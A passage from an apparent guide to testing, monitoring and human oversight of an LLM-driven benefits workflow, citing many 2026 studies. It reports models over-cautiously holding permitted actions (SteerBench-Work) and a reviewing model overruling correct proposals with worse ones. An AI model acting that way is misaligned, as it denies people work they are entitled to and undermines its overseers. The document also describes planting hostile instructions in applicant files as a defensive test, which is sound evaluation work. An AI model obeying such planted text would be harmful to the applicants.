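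The state's own review concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", but this leaves open how they perform against a user determined to get around them. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but doctors were still authorising every request, so this record cannot show how the system would perform alone. In Doctronic's data, the system's recommendations matched doctors' decisions in more than 99 per cent of cases, but agreement on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how it would handle deliberate manipulation. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt in March. Doctors were still reviewing all renewals in July, when the company expected to move to full automation soon. By October, Utah's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026,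 *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) is the most useful document for designers because it deals with false and missing facts. The pharmacy database shows which medicines a patient collected, but it does not reliably show a recent blood test, a new kidney disease or a doctor's decision to stop the medicine, and the patient may not mention them. The memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm medicine, from the list and requiring the system to ask about bleeding before each renewal of certain medicines that prevent blood clots. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician.

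A patient who wants the medicine can answer "no" to every question. The memorandum therefore also proposes recent laboratory results and regular visits to a physician for these medicines. A laboratory result is harder to fake than an answer to a chatbot if the laboratory supplies it directly.

The office did not require access to the patient's full health record for every renewal. It cited an estimate that 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and feared that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot could help most. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and record the reason if they decline. The hardship fund faces the same problem with tenants who have no written contract. It can keep the records check for automatic payments and send these tenants to a caseworker, who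 can phone the landlord or visit the flat.

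## Testing the workflow before and after release

The fund can find many faults in its workflow before real applicants use it. It runs six tests, starting with the deterministic software and moving on to the model, whose behavior can vary between runs. The fund tests every move in the graph, tries each rule at its boundary, replays past cases, repeats runs, changes one fact at a time and adds untrusted text.

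### Every move and every boundary

The first test makes the software take every permitted move and refuse the others. Testers track their progress with two ratios defined in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models* (2026): vertex coverage, the share of steps the tests reach, and edge coverage, the share of moves they use. The fund needs full edge coverage because a few ordinary applications can reach every working step without using any handover.

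A real model may rarely make the move a tester wants to see. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) therefore recommends mocking, which means replacing the model with a stand-in that returns prepared output. Testers can make the stand-in return a report of an unreadable file, a request for a fifteenth question or a proposal for a route called "refuse". Faults show up as cases that get stuck, end in the wrong place or make a move that isn't in the graph.

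Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, found that reaching every connection in a workflow is difficult with a real model. They turned ten multi-agent workflows into graphs and had a model write requests aimed at each connection. Within a limited number of attempts, the requests triggered 54 of 75 permitted tool calls and 36 of 48 handovers between agents. Other requests, designed to provoke 248 forbidden tool calls, triggered 23 of them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a restriction as tested only if the log contains explicit evidence, such as a refusal. Without that evidence, a log with no forbidden payments might only mean that no test was designed to provoke one.

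The boundary test for the amount rule uses requests for 499, 500 and 501. Only the request for 501 should trigger the rule. If 500 triggers it too, someone has programmed "500 or more" instead of "above 500".

The emergency rule depends on whether the home has food, heat, a child and a medically dependent person, each recorded as yes, no or unclear. Software can test all 81 combinations. A case may skip same-day review in only 17 of them, where the record shows that the home has both food and heat or that neither a child nor a medically dependent person lives there. If the code skips review in any other number of combinations, it contains an error.

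These tests give the rule correct facts. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes an insurance workflow whose strictest rules run in ordinary code, so their results can be wrong only if an earlier step extracted a field incorrectly. The fund should therefore also test its boundary cases as letters, including the landlord's letter about the engineer's visit. If the rule passes when given the facts directly but fails when given the letter, the workflow extracted the facts incorrectly.

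### Past cases and independent labels

The third test runs old applications through the workflow and compares each route with a reference label, the route a competent person would choose. Valid but wrong outputs show up as disagreements with the labels. Old applications cannot test the new interview because those applicants answered different questions, so the fund also needs volunteers to play applicants.

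The labels must come from people who did not write the rules. Otherwise, as in the onboarding study, a perfect score only confirms that the code works. At the fund, two caseworkers who have not seen the emergency rule can each choose a route for every file, with a third settling disagreements. They might well choose same-day review for someone who lives alone without heating, whom the rule doesn't cover. That case would count as a miss and show the fund a gap in its policy.

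Outside reviewers may also find that a label makes no sense. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had one practitioner in each field review their invented hiring, lending and medical cases. The clinician rejected three labels that marked patients as a clear "no", because triage sets priorities and does not turn patients away.

The fund can summarise its results with five measures. The example figures are invented.

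| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on critical cases | Emergencies sent to same-day review, as a share of all emergencies | 76 of 80, or 95% |
| Precision | Emergencies sent to same-day review, as a share of all cases sent there | 76 of 95, or 80% |
| Fallback rate | Cases in which the software used the fallback, as a share of all cases | 12 of 1,000, or 1.2% |
| Override rate | Cases in which a rule changed the model's route, as a share of all cases | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |
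| Run-to-run agreement | Cases with the same route in every repeat, as a share of all repeated cases | 188 of 200, or 94% |

The table omits overall accuracy because it can hide failures on rare cases. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, one workflow sends all 80 emergencies to the ordinary queue and handles the other 920 cases correctly. Its accuracy is 92 per cent, but its recall for emergencies is zero. A second workflow catches 78 of the emergencies but also sends 100 other cases to same-day review. Its recall is 97.5 per cent and its accuracy is 89.8 per cent, so a fund that chose by accuracy would pick the first workflow.

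A correct route can also rest on the wrong evidence. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores both an agent's answer and the record of what the agent searched and opened. In one case study, an agent gave a plausible answer without ever retrieving the document that the answer depended on. Two LLM judges scored the answer 0.85 or more, while GroundEval scored it zero. When the fund replays a case, it should check that the agent opened every file before recording that the applicant sent no eviction notice.

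### How many cases are enough

Suppose the workflow catches every emergency in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* emergencies is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Emergencies tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
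|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A typical month's files contain 80 emergencies, so a perfect result on one month is still compatible with missing about three a month. To get the upper bound on the miss rate below 1 per cent, the fund needs to test 299 emergencies without a miss, which takes almost four months of files. Even then, it could miss nearly ten a year. If there is one miss in the test, the fund needs 473 emergencies.

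The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble live ones. Rewording 20 letters fifteen times each does not produce 300 independent cases, and files from the summer contain few broken boilers. The bound also fails if the fund adjusts its prompt after seeing the misses and then reports the result on the same files, so the fund should keep a final set of files that nobody uses for adjustments. The fund needs the sample to measure how well the agent reads, but not to check the emergency rule, because that test covers all 81 combinations.

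### Repeated runs

The fourth test sends the same application through the workflow several times. A case is unstable if its route changes between runs, for example from automatic payment to caseworker review. The fund should always report the number of runs, because more runs give a case more chances to change route. If a case takes its usual route nine times in ten and the same alternative route otherwise, two runs will agree 82 per cent of the time, but ten runs will all agree only 35 per cent of the time.

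A rule can make repeated runs agree even when the model's proposals differ. Pacella and colleagues found that their floor raised agreement over three runs from 0.73 to 1.0 for Qwen2.5, because the software returned the floor level whenever the model proposed anything lower. The fund should therefore measure agreement on the model's proposals as well as on the final routes.

An average over repeated runs can hide a bad one. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran eight models 50 times each on data-collection tasks. GPT-5 averaged 0.930 out of 1 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored zero, while Haiku's scored 0.787.

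To find out where runs diverge, the fund has to compare choices made in the same situation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, merge the runs of one task into a graph in which each node is a state that several runs reached. Agreement at a node is

*S* = pairs of runs that chose the same action / all pairs of runs

In a household task, five of ten runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 20 matched on this first action, so *S* is 0.44. Later in the task, all ten runs chose the same actions at every shared state, and *S* was 1. All ten runs succeeded, so low agreement at one step does not necessarily lead to failure.

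Ma and colleagues then score each task by averaging agreement over the whole task, giving more weight to states that more runs reached. They tested this score using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen task that an agent usually completes scores higher than a randomly chosen task that it usually fails. Guessing gives 0.5. Over three models and three benchmarks, the average AUROC was 0.811 for this score and 0.769 for the agents' ratings of their own confidence.

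The method did worst on a shopping benchmark, at 0.64 to 0.72. Ma and colleagues suggest that shopping follows a fixed sequence of searching, choosing and buying, so even failed runs look alike. The fund's workflow also has a fixed sequence, so agreement between runs is a weak sign of correctness. If ten runs all misread "attended on Tuesday" the same way, they agree perfectly. Disagreement between runs is more useful because it identifies the letters and questions that the fund should examine.

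### Changing one fact at a time

The fifth test compares two versions of an application that differ in one detail. Some changes should alter the outcome. For example, if a letter is edited to report broken heating instead of working heating, and the route for a family with a toddler stays the same, the agent has missed or ignored the broken heating. Other changes, such as to the order of the files or the applicant's name, should make no difference.

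*AgentFairBench* applies this method to names. Its invented profiles contain no demographic information except a name that suggests one of six combinations of race and gender (White, Black or Hispanic; male or female). The model returns a yes-or-no decision and a score for each profile. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models.

In their first draft, the researchers compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores with the gap between two runs of the same profile. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they mistook for substantial bias and later corrected. Six random numbers usually spread more widely than two. With normally distributed noise, the expected ratio is 2.25 even if names have no effect, so almost all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two. A fund that compares several groups needs a noise estimate based on the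 same number of scores.

Morla and colleagues analysed 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, shuffling the name groups within each profile to see how often chance alone would produce such a consistent difference. After correction for the number of tests, only four of the 34 showed a significant difference, all in hiring. In those four, the average scores of the highest and lowest groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and candidates with names suggesting white men scored lowest. In one, the model advanced 50.0 per cent of these candidates and 64.6 per cent of those with names suggesting black women. The ratio of the two rates, 0.77, is below the 0.8 threshold that US regulators use to screen for unequal selection.

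The test has too few profiles to rule out moderate effects, and with only five names per group it cannot separate a group's effect from that of particular names. Names also suggest class and, for some groups, immigration. Three of the four models came from one company. Morla and colleagues recommend using 36 profiles with three runs per name group to detect a shift half the size of the normal variation between runs. Testing six groups would take 648 calls, which should cost only a few dollars, since the team paid about $2.20 for 1,080 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5.

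The fund should run such a test on its own prompt and scales. It can also present the same case in fluent and broken English, or in another language, since writing style may affect its applicants' scores more than names do.

### Adding untrusted text

In the sixth test, the fund adds hostile text to files whose correct route it already knows. Some passages contain instructions, some ask for a slightly higher score, and some contain only a false claim. Some of the text should harm the applicant, such as a landlord's claim that the heating works.

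A successful attack can pass every validation check, so testers can detect it only by comparing the results with those from the clean file, which might show that urgency rose from 1 to 4. The fund should also run the clean files twice, because some results change by chance. If 3 of 100 clean cases move to a less cautious route on the second run, and 11 of 100 altered cases do, the altered text probably caused about eight of those 11 moves. Testers also need to keep writing new attacks, as *AutoDojo* showed.

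### Removing one control at a time

The tests so far measure the whole workflow. To measure what one control contributes, the fund runs the same cases without it. This is easy for a floor, which acts after the model has finished. The fund saves the model's proposals and applies the rules to them twice, with and without the floor. The difference in missed emergencies is the floor's contribution, unaffected by chance variation between model runs because the proposals are identical.

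Removing an earlier control, such as the approved questions, changes what the model reads, so the fund has to run the model again several times. Controls can also overlap. If the tick-box on the form and the agent's interview both identify the same emergency, removing only one changes nothing, so each looks useless. The fund has to remove both to see their combined effect.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of why the parts need to be tested together. Their benchmark, ComtradeBench, asks a model to collect trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. In the original version, the scaffold, the code around the model, did all of this itself. The scorer checked the format of the submission and the accompanying report but did not compare the records with the true ones, so invented records received the same scores as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues changed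 the scaffold and the scorer separately and together, using seven models.

| Who makes the choices | Scores from the original scorer | Scores against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 0.987 for every model | 1.000 for every model |
| Model | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

All seven models submitted identical data when the scaffold made the choices, so even a correct scorer would have given them the same score. With the models making the choices, the original scorer gave Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 although none of its records were correct, and gave GPT-5 only 0.768 for perfect records. The scores showed the models' differences accurately only once the models made the choices and the scorer was corrected. This part of the study used one task with five repeats, but the identical submissions leave little doubt that the scaffold had hidden those differences.

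The scores of 1.000 in the top row correctly measured the whole system, because the scaffold did deliver the right records, but they contain no information about the models. The fund therefore needs two sets of results. The final routes help it decide whether to release the workflow, and the model's proposals before any override help it choose between models and see how much the workflow depends on the rules.

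### Monitoring after release

Once the workflow is live, the fund no longer has a reference label for every case, but it can still count overrides and fallbacks. A rising override rate may mean that the model's judgement has worsened, or only that the weather is colder. To tell these apart, the fund takes the cases that met the rule and calculates what share were emergencies in which the rule raised the route.

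| Month | Cases that met the emergency rule | Routes the rule raised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Cold | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| After a prompt change | 80 | 40 | 50% |

The results call for more caseworkers in the cold month and an investigation of the prompt in the last month. Small changes happen by chance. With 80 cases a month and a usual share of 20 per cent, the count will fall between about 9 and 23 in most months.

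Frequent overrides of the same kind usually indicate a fault that the fund can fix at its source. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework that corrects agents' output with written rules. Developers using it periodically move frequent corrections into the agent's permanent logic. The framework also keeps the original output beside the corrected one, and the fund must do the same to count overrides.

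A falling override rate can be more dangerous than a rising one. If the agent starts recording "heating: yes" for every applicant, the emergency rule stops firing and the monthly figures appear to improve. The fund can detect this by tracking how often each rule's condition is true and by having staff check a random sample of automatic payments.

A rising fallback rate means that more outputs are missing or invalid. Applicants may be uploading a new type of file, letters may be taking too long to read within the time limit, or the model may have changed its output format. The fund should count fallbacks separately for each step. In the onboarding study, Llama 3.1 triggered the fallback for 23 per cent of profiles, but mostly on the choice between remote and office work, not on the approval decision. A low rate doesn't mean the scores are good, because constrained decoding can keep the rate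 near zero while the scores get worse.

The fund should decide in advance which readings will stop automatic payments, because without a set limit staff can always find a reason to wait another month. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes something similar for banks, where evidence from live use can void an agent's approval and send the agent back for a new decision.

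### When the model changes

A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail cases that the old one handled correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this for models that judge search results. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a simple prompt, got wrong 2.3 per cent of the judgements that 3.7 Flash had got right, and Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7 per cent of those that Llama 3 had got right. If an update had a 2.3 per cent loss at the fund, it would misroute about 22 of the 950 applicants a month whom the old version routed correctly.

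Losses were much higher for nearly all model families when the prompt used a rigid, multi-step rubric. The study's hypothesis is that a small change in one step can alter the whole result, which gives the fund a reason to look closely at its four narrow questions about urgency after an update.

Nobody has a reliable way to choose which cases are risky enough to retest after a model update, even though testing only those would save time. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates on six benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, the new version's confidence best predicted which questions it would get wrong after the old version had answered them correctly. Comparisons between the two versions worked better on harder mathematics and code. The fund should therefore repeat every test that involves the model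 and compare the versions case by case, because both may catch 76 of 80 emergencies but miss a different four.

The fund may not know that a model has been updated, because providers can change a hosted model without changing the address that software uses to reach it (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where the provider allows it and regularly running canary cases, a small set whose usual results are known. If several canary results change on the same day by more than they normally vary between runs, the fund should treat this as an update.

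While the fund retests a new model version, it can keep using the fixed version it has already tested, if that is still available. In that case, the rule in *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter than necessary. It would suspend an agent as soon as its provider releases a new version, with no exceptions for the two highest-risk classes. If the provider has replaced the tested version, the fund should send every application to a caseworker until the new one passes, with emergencies still going to same-day review. Providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), so the fund should budget for a full retest about once a year and for enough caseworkers to handle all 1,000 applications a month during the retest.

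## Human review, reasons and records

Most of the fund's safeguards end with a caseworker, who handles emergencies, large requests, thin evidence and whatever the agent hands over. This improves accuracy only if caseworkers repair more proposals than they spoil. Suppose 90 of 100 proposals are right, and a reviewer corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones but also changes 5 per cent of the right ones for the worse. The review repairs 3 cases and spoils 4.5. If *p* is the share of proposals that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of right ones that the reviewer spoils, review raises accuracy only when

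(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *s*

The condition becomes harder to meet as the model improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more good proposals to spoil.

### Whether people correct wrong recommendations

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on the rules for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong.

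| Suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

Caseworkers followed wrong suggestions on easy questions, which cut their accuracy by two-thirds. They also rejected some good advice. On hard questions, those who saw only correct suggestions still got only 65 per cent right, compared with 22 per cent in the control group. Unlike in real casework, participants were asked not to look anything up and had no client waiting. More than a third failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too.

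A better model may make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a recruitment study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had high-quality AI, an effect known as "falling asleep at the wheel". The fund should also measure its reviewers more than once, because early results may not last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits.

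The form of the AI's advice can also affect how well people decide. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law that each post broke. One group had no AI help, one saw a single suggested law with a short rationale, and one saw arguments for and against several laws. Each person with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another. When the wrong advice was close to correct, such as a closely related law, people who saw the arguments were 28 percentage points more accurate than those who saw one suggestion. The single suggestion led to faster decisions when it was right, but it did not improve the reasons that people wrote and sometimes made them worse. Participants judged only two illegal posts each, so the experiment does not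 show whether caseworkers would keep reading both sides over many cases.

### What the reviewer sees first

People give more weight to an AI's conclusion if they see it before the evidence. In an experiment with product reviews, *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary influenced opinions more when it came before the customers' reviews than after them. The customers' reviews had the same influence in either position. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) found a similar effect with numerical estimates. People's estimates moved on average 51 per cent of the way from a misleading number to the true value when they saw that number before the background information, and 68 per cent of the way when they saw it afterwards.

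Neither experiment involved benefits, but both point to the same order for the caseworker's screen:

1. The application, interview and letters, with the relevant passages highlighted and a label showing whether each fact comes from the applicant or from an independent record.
2. Any rule that fired, with the facts it used, such as "Emergency rule: no heat (interview), child aged two (residents' register)".
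3. A box for the caseworker's provisional decision.
4. The model's scores and proposed route, with the evidence for and against.

The caseworker sees the proposal last because it can be most misleading in the cases where the rule matters most. A caseworker who first reads "automatic payment, urgency 1" may assume that the emergency rule raised a false alarm. The screen has to show the whole letter because the model chose the highlighted passages and may have missed the important one.

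Writing down a provisional decision takes time, and the fund can test whether it is worthwhile. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends randomly assigning reviewers to different screens, including one with no AI prediction, one with a prediction alone and one with reasons linked to evidence. It suggests measuring decision time, how often reviewers correct the system and how serious the remaining errors are. The fund can run this test on old files, with mistakes planted in some of them.

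### The referral load

The fund receives 1,000 applications a month, of which 80 need same-day review. Suppose the workflow catches all 80 but also sends 6.5 per cent of the other 920 to same-day review. That adds about 60 cases, so the queue holds 140, of which 57 per cent belong there. The small error rate makes the queue 75 per cent longer because far more applications don't need same-day review than do.

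If each review takes 45 minutes, the monthly work rises from 60 hours to 105, and the average over 20 working days rises from four cases a day to seven. If cases arrive independently, 12 or more will arrive on about one working day a month, and reviewing them will take at least nine hours. With only the 80 genuine cases, this would happen once in four or five years. Cold weather makes genuine cases arrive together, so the fund needs more spare capacity than this calculation suggests.

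False alarms can also make caseworkers less attentive. If they get used to finding nothing wrong and dismiss one in 20 genuine emergencies, they miss four a month. The emergency rule misses about as many because the agent misreads the facts, so careless review could double the number of families whose emergencies the fund misses.

If a clerk spent five minutes on the telephone with each of the 140 applicants, asking about heat, food and who lives in the home, the calls would take about 12 hours and could save up to 45 hours of unnecessary review. Anyone who does not answer should stay in the same-day queue.

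The agent may add to reviewers' workload by asking for help too often. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests whether models let a proposed action go ahead or hold it for a person. Each of its 106 scenarios gives the model a request, a proposed action and the available evidence. In one, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 model set-ups held the action. Twenty-four of them also held the action in a matching scenario, where the agent had one notice to send and signed checks confirmed the debt, the legal basis and the procedure.

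Overall, the models held 28.1 per cent of the actions that should have gone ahead and allowed 1.0 per cent of those that should not have. The first figure is uncertain. It fell to 19.4 per cent without 17 scenarios in which the test software had inferred a risk flag from keywords, and rose to 41.1 per cent when the majority view of three human raters served as the answer key. The actions that should have gone ahead may also have been harder to judge. But the models were too cautious under every version of the test.

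This is consistent with the evidence that agents overstep their limits, because SteerBench-Work explicitly asks the model whether an action should go ahead, while an agent in the middle of a task may never ask itself that. If the fund's agent wrongly sent 28.1 per cent of the 920 non-urgent cases to same-day review, only 24 per cent of the cases in the same-day queue would belong there. The fund should therefore send the agent's ordinary handovers to the ordinary queue and use written conditions to choose same-day cases.

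Caseworkers also need time to check some of the automatic payments. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by the measured bias in each. Reviewing the top 5 per cent found 55 per cent of the harmed candidates, compared with 6 per cent for a random sample of the same size. The fund could likewise start with payments whose route changed between repeated runs. It should still check a random sample to look for errors that the ranking does not measure.

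### Who may overrule whom

A reviewer's power to change a decision matters as much as the reviewer's skill. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tests this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. In each task, the reviewing model sees a proposal chosen from seven options. The choice must be the best of the options that satisfy a fixed constraint. Under one rule, called broad override, the reviewer's recommendation always takes effect. Under another, called an evidence gate, it takes effect only if the reviewer supplies figures showing that the proposal breaks the constraint and the replacement satisfies it, and software checks those figures.

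With broad override, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. With the gate, all 96 remained unchanged. The gate's advantage here follows from its rule, since a correct proposal breaks no constraint, but the experiment shows how much damage an unrestricted reviewer can do.

Ali then gave the reviewers a fixed menu: keep the proposal, replace it or escalate. Each model reviewed 48 proposals of each kind.

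| Proposal | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Kept all 48 | Replaced all 48 with worse ones |
| Breaks the constraint | Repaired 27, kept 19 | Repaired 47 |
| Permitted but not the best | Kept all 48 | Found the best option in 30, broke the constraint in 5 |

The menu stopped Qwen from spoiling correct proposals, but Qwen also declined every useful improvement and left 19 violations in place. The menu did not restrain Mistral. Neither model escalated any cases, so a designer cannot assume that a model will use an option to ask a person just because it is available.

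An evidence gate can make choices worse, because it blocks improvements to proposals that break no rule. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, the gate raised Mistral's share of best choices by 40.6 percentage points when the proposal was already correct and lowered it by 87.5 points when the proposal was permitted but not the best. Among permitted proposals, the gate therefore helps on average only if more than 68.3 per cent are already the best (87.5 / (87.5 + 40.6)). For Qwen the threshold is 46.2 per cent. These are small models choosing from tables, so the fund would need its own figures.

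The fund can give each reviewer different powers according to the harm a mistake would do.

| Who | May do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A second model | Add a referral | None, but it may not lower a route or change a score |
| A caseworker | Raise any route | None |
| A caseworker | Move a case out of same-day review | Evidence that the rule's facts were wrong, such as a call to the home |
| A caseworker | Refuse an application | Reasons in the caseworker's own words |
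| A supervisor | Make an exception when the facts were right | A written reason, which the policy team also reads |

The agent is not allowed to overrule anyone. But caseworkers' authority to override it is useless if they are penalized for doing so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the system not harm a caseworker's career, and that training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong. Rewarding caseworkers for the number of cases they close gives them a reason to agree with the model.

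### What the law asks

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

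The EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning probably applies within one organisation. If the fund's caseworkers refused nearly everyone with a low fit score, their signatures might not take the decision outside Article 22.

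In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

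The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these requirements into questions for an employer, such as whether the screen offers several alternatives instead of a single prediction. Article 86 gives people affected by many of these systems' decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated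 products.

Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology whose output materially influences a consequential decision in areas including work, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. An organisation that uses such technology must:

- tell people about it beforehand, for which a prominent public notice is enough;
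- explain an adverse outcome, and the technology's part in it, within 30 days;
- let the person correct inaccurate personal data;
- offer "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable;
- keep records for at least three years.

The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". The right to correct data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could correct "heating: yes" but could not demand a higher urgency score. The fund should score the case again after such a correction, since the wrong fact may have lowered the score.

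The details of Colorado's law are unsettled. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would clarify when human review is meaningful. According to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), the August draft calls for documented review and access to understandable scores. The department revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the law takes effect. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

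California's rules start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only when technology makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. Unlike Colorado's law, California's rules do not cover public benefits.

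The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B already require US lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Colorado accepts the federal notice if it also meets the state's requirements.

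A logged rule makes some of these duties easy to meet and does nothing for others.

| Duty | What a logged rule supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons for refusing credit | The limit and the applicant's figure | Reasons for any part of the refusal that came from a model's score |
| Explanation under the GDPR | The condition, the facts and the change that would have altered the result | How the model obtained the facts |
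| Colorado's account of the technology's role | Which step the rule settled | What the model contributed, in plain language |
| Record-keeping | The rule's version, inputs and result | Records of the model and the reviewer |
| Human review | Nothing | A trained person with time, evidence and authority |

### Why a written rationale may not be the reason

The fund can explain exactly why it sent a request for 650 to a caseworker, because the decision followed from the amount rule, which would not have applied to a request for 500. It cannot be as certain why the model gave an evidence score of 1, even if the model wrote a fluent explanation.

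The model that gives the score also writes the rationale, and the rationale may not mention everything that influenced the score. Even if the model writes the rationale first, as it does with its quotes, other features of the input can influence both. In Li's study, for example, the order of the options changed many of one model's answers, and a rationale that discussed only the facts of the case would not have mentioned the order.

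The difference between a model's stated reasons and its actual reasons matters most when the law requires the actual ones. Suppose a lender's model lowers a score because of the style of an applicant's letter, then writes "unstable employment" as the reason. A refusal notice that repeats those words gives a specific but false reason. Checking the model's quotes against the application does not solve the problem, because the applicant may really have changed jobs twice.

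Building the urgency score from four small answers makes it easier to explain, but the fund still does not know why the model gave each answer. It can investigate by repeating its one-fact test on the case. If adding a repair bill regularly raises the evidence score from 1 to 3, the fund has good evidence that the missing bill lowered the score. This is close to the kind of explanation the court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

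For a refusal, the caseworker should write their own reasons rather than copy the model's. A caseworker who has just seen a low score may still find reasons to agree with it, so caseworkers enter a provisional decision before the screen shows the score.

### The case record

An adequate record lets someone who was not involved reconstruct what happened. The table shows the record for the family with the broken boiler, who asked for 320.

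| Field | What the fund stores |
|---|---|
| Versions | The version numbers of the graph, questions, prompt, schema, rules and model |
| Interview | The exact wording of each question, the answer, and any "skipped" or "unclear" mark |
| Files | Each original, who supplied it, when it arrived, and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes |
| Facts | "Heating: no", with the supporting passage; "child aged two", with the register entry |
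| Model output | Every attempt, including any that failed validation; urgency 1, automatic payment proposed |
| Rules | Amount rule not met; emergency rule met, floor of 2 |
| Route | Same-day review, raised by the emergency rule |
| Review | The caseworker, what the screen showed and in what order, the provisional and final decisions, the reasons and the time taken |
| Afterwards | Notices sent, corrections, appeals and their results |

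The fund has to store the model's original output because running the model again may produce a different one. But anyone who reruns the rules on the stored facts with the right version of the code should get the same route. If they do not, either the record or the software is faulty.

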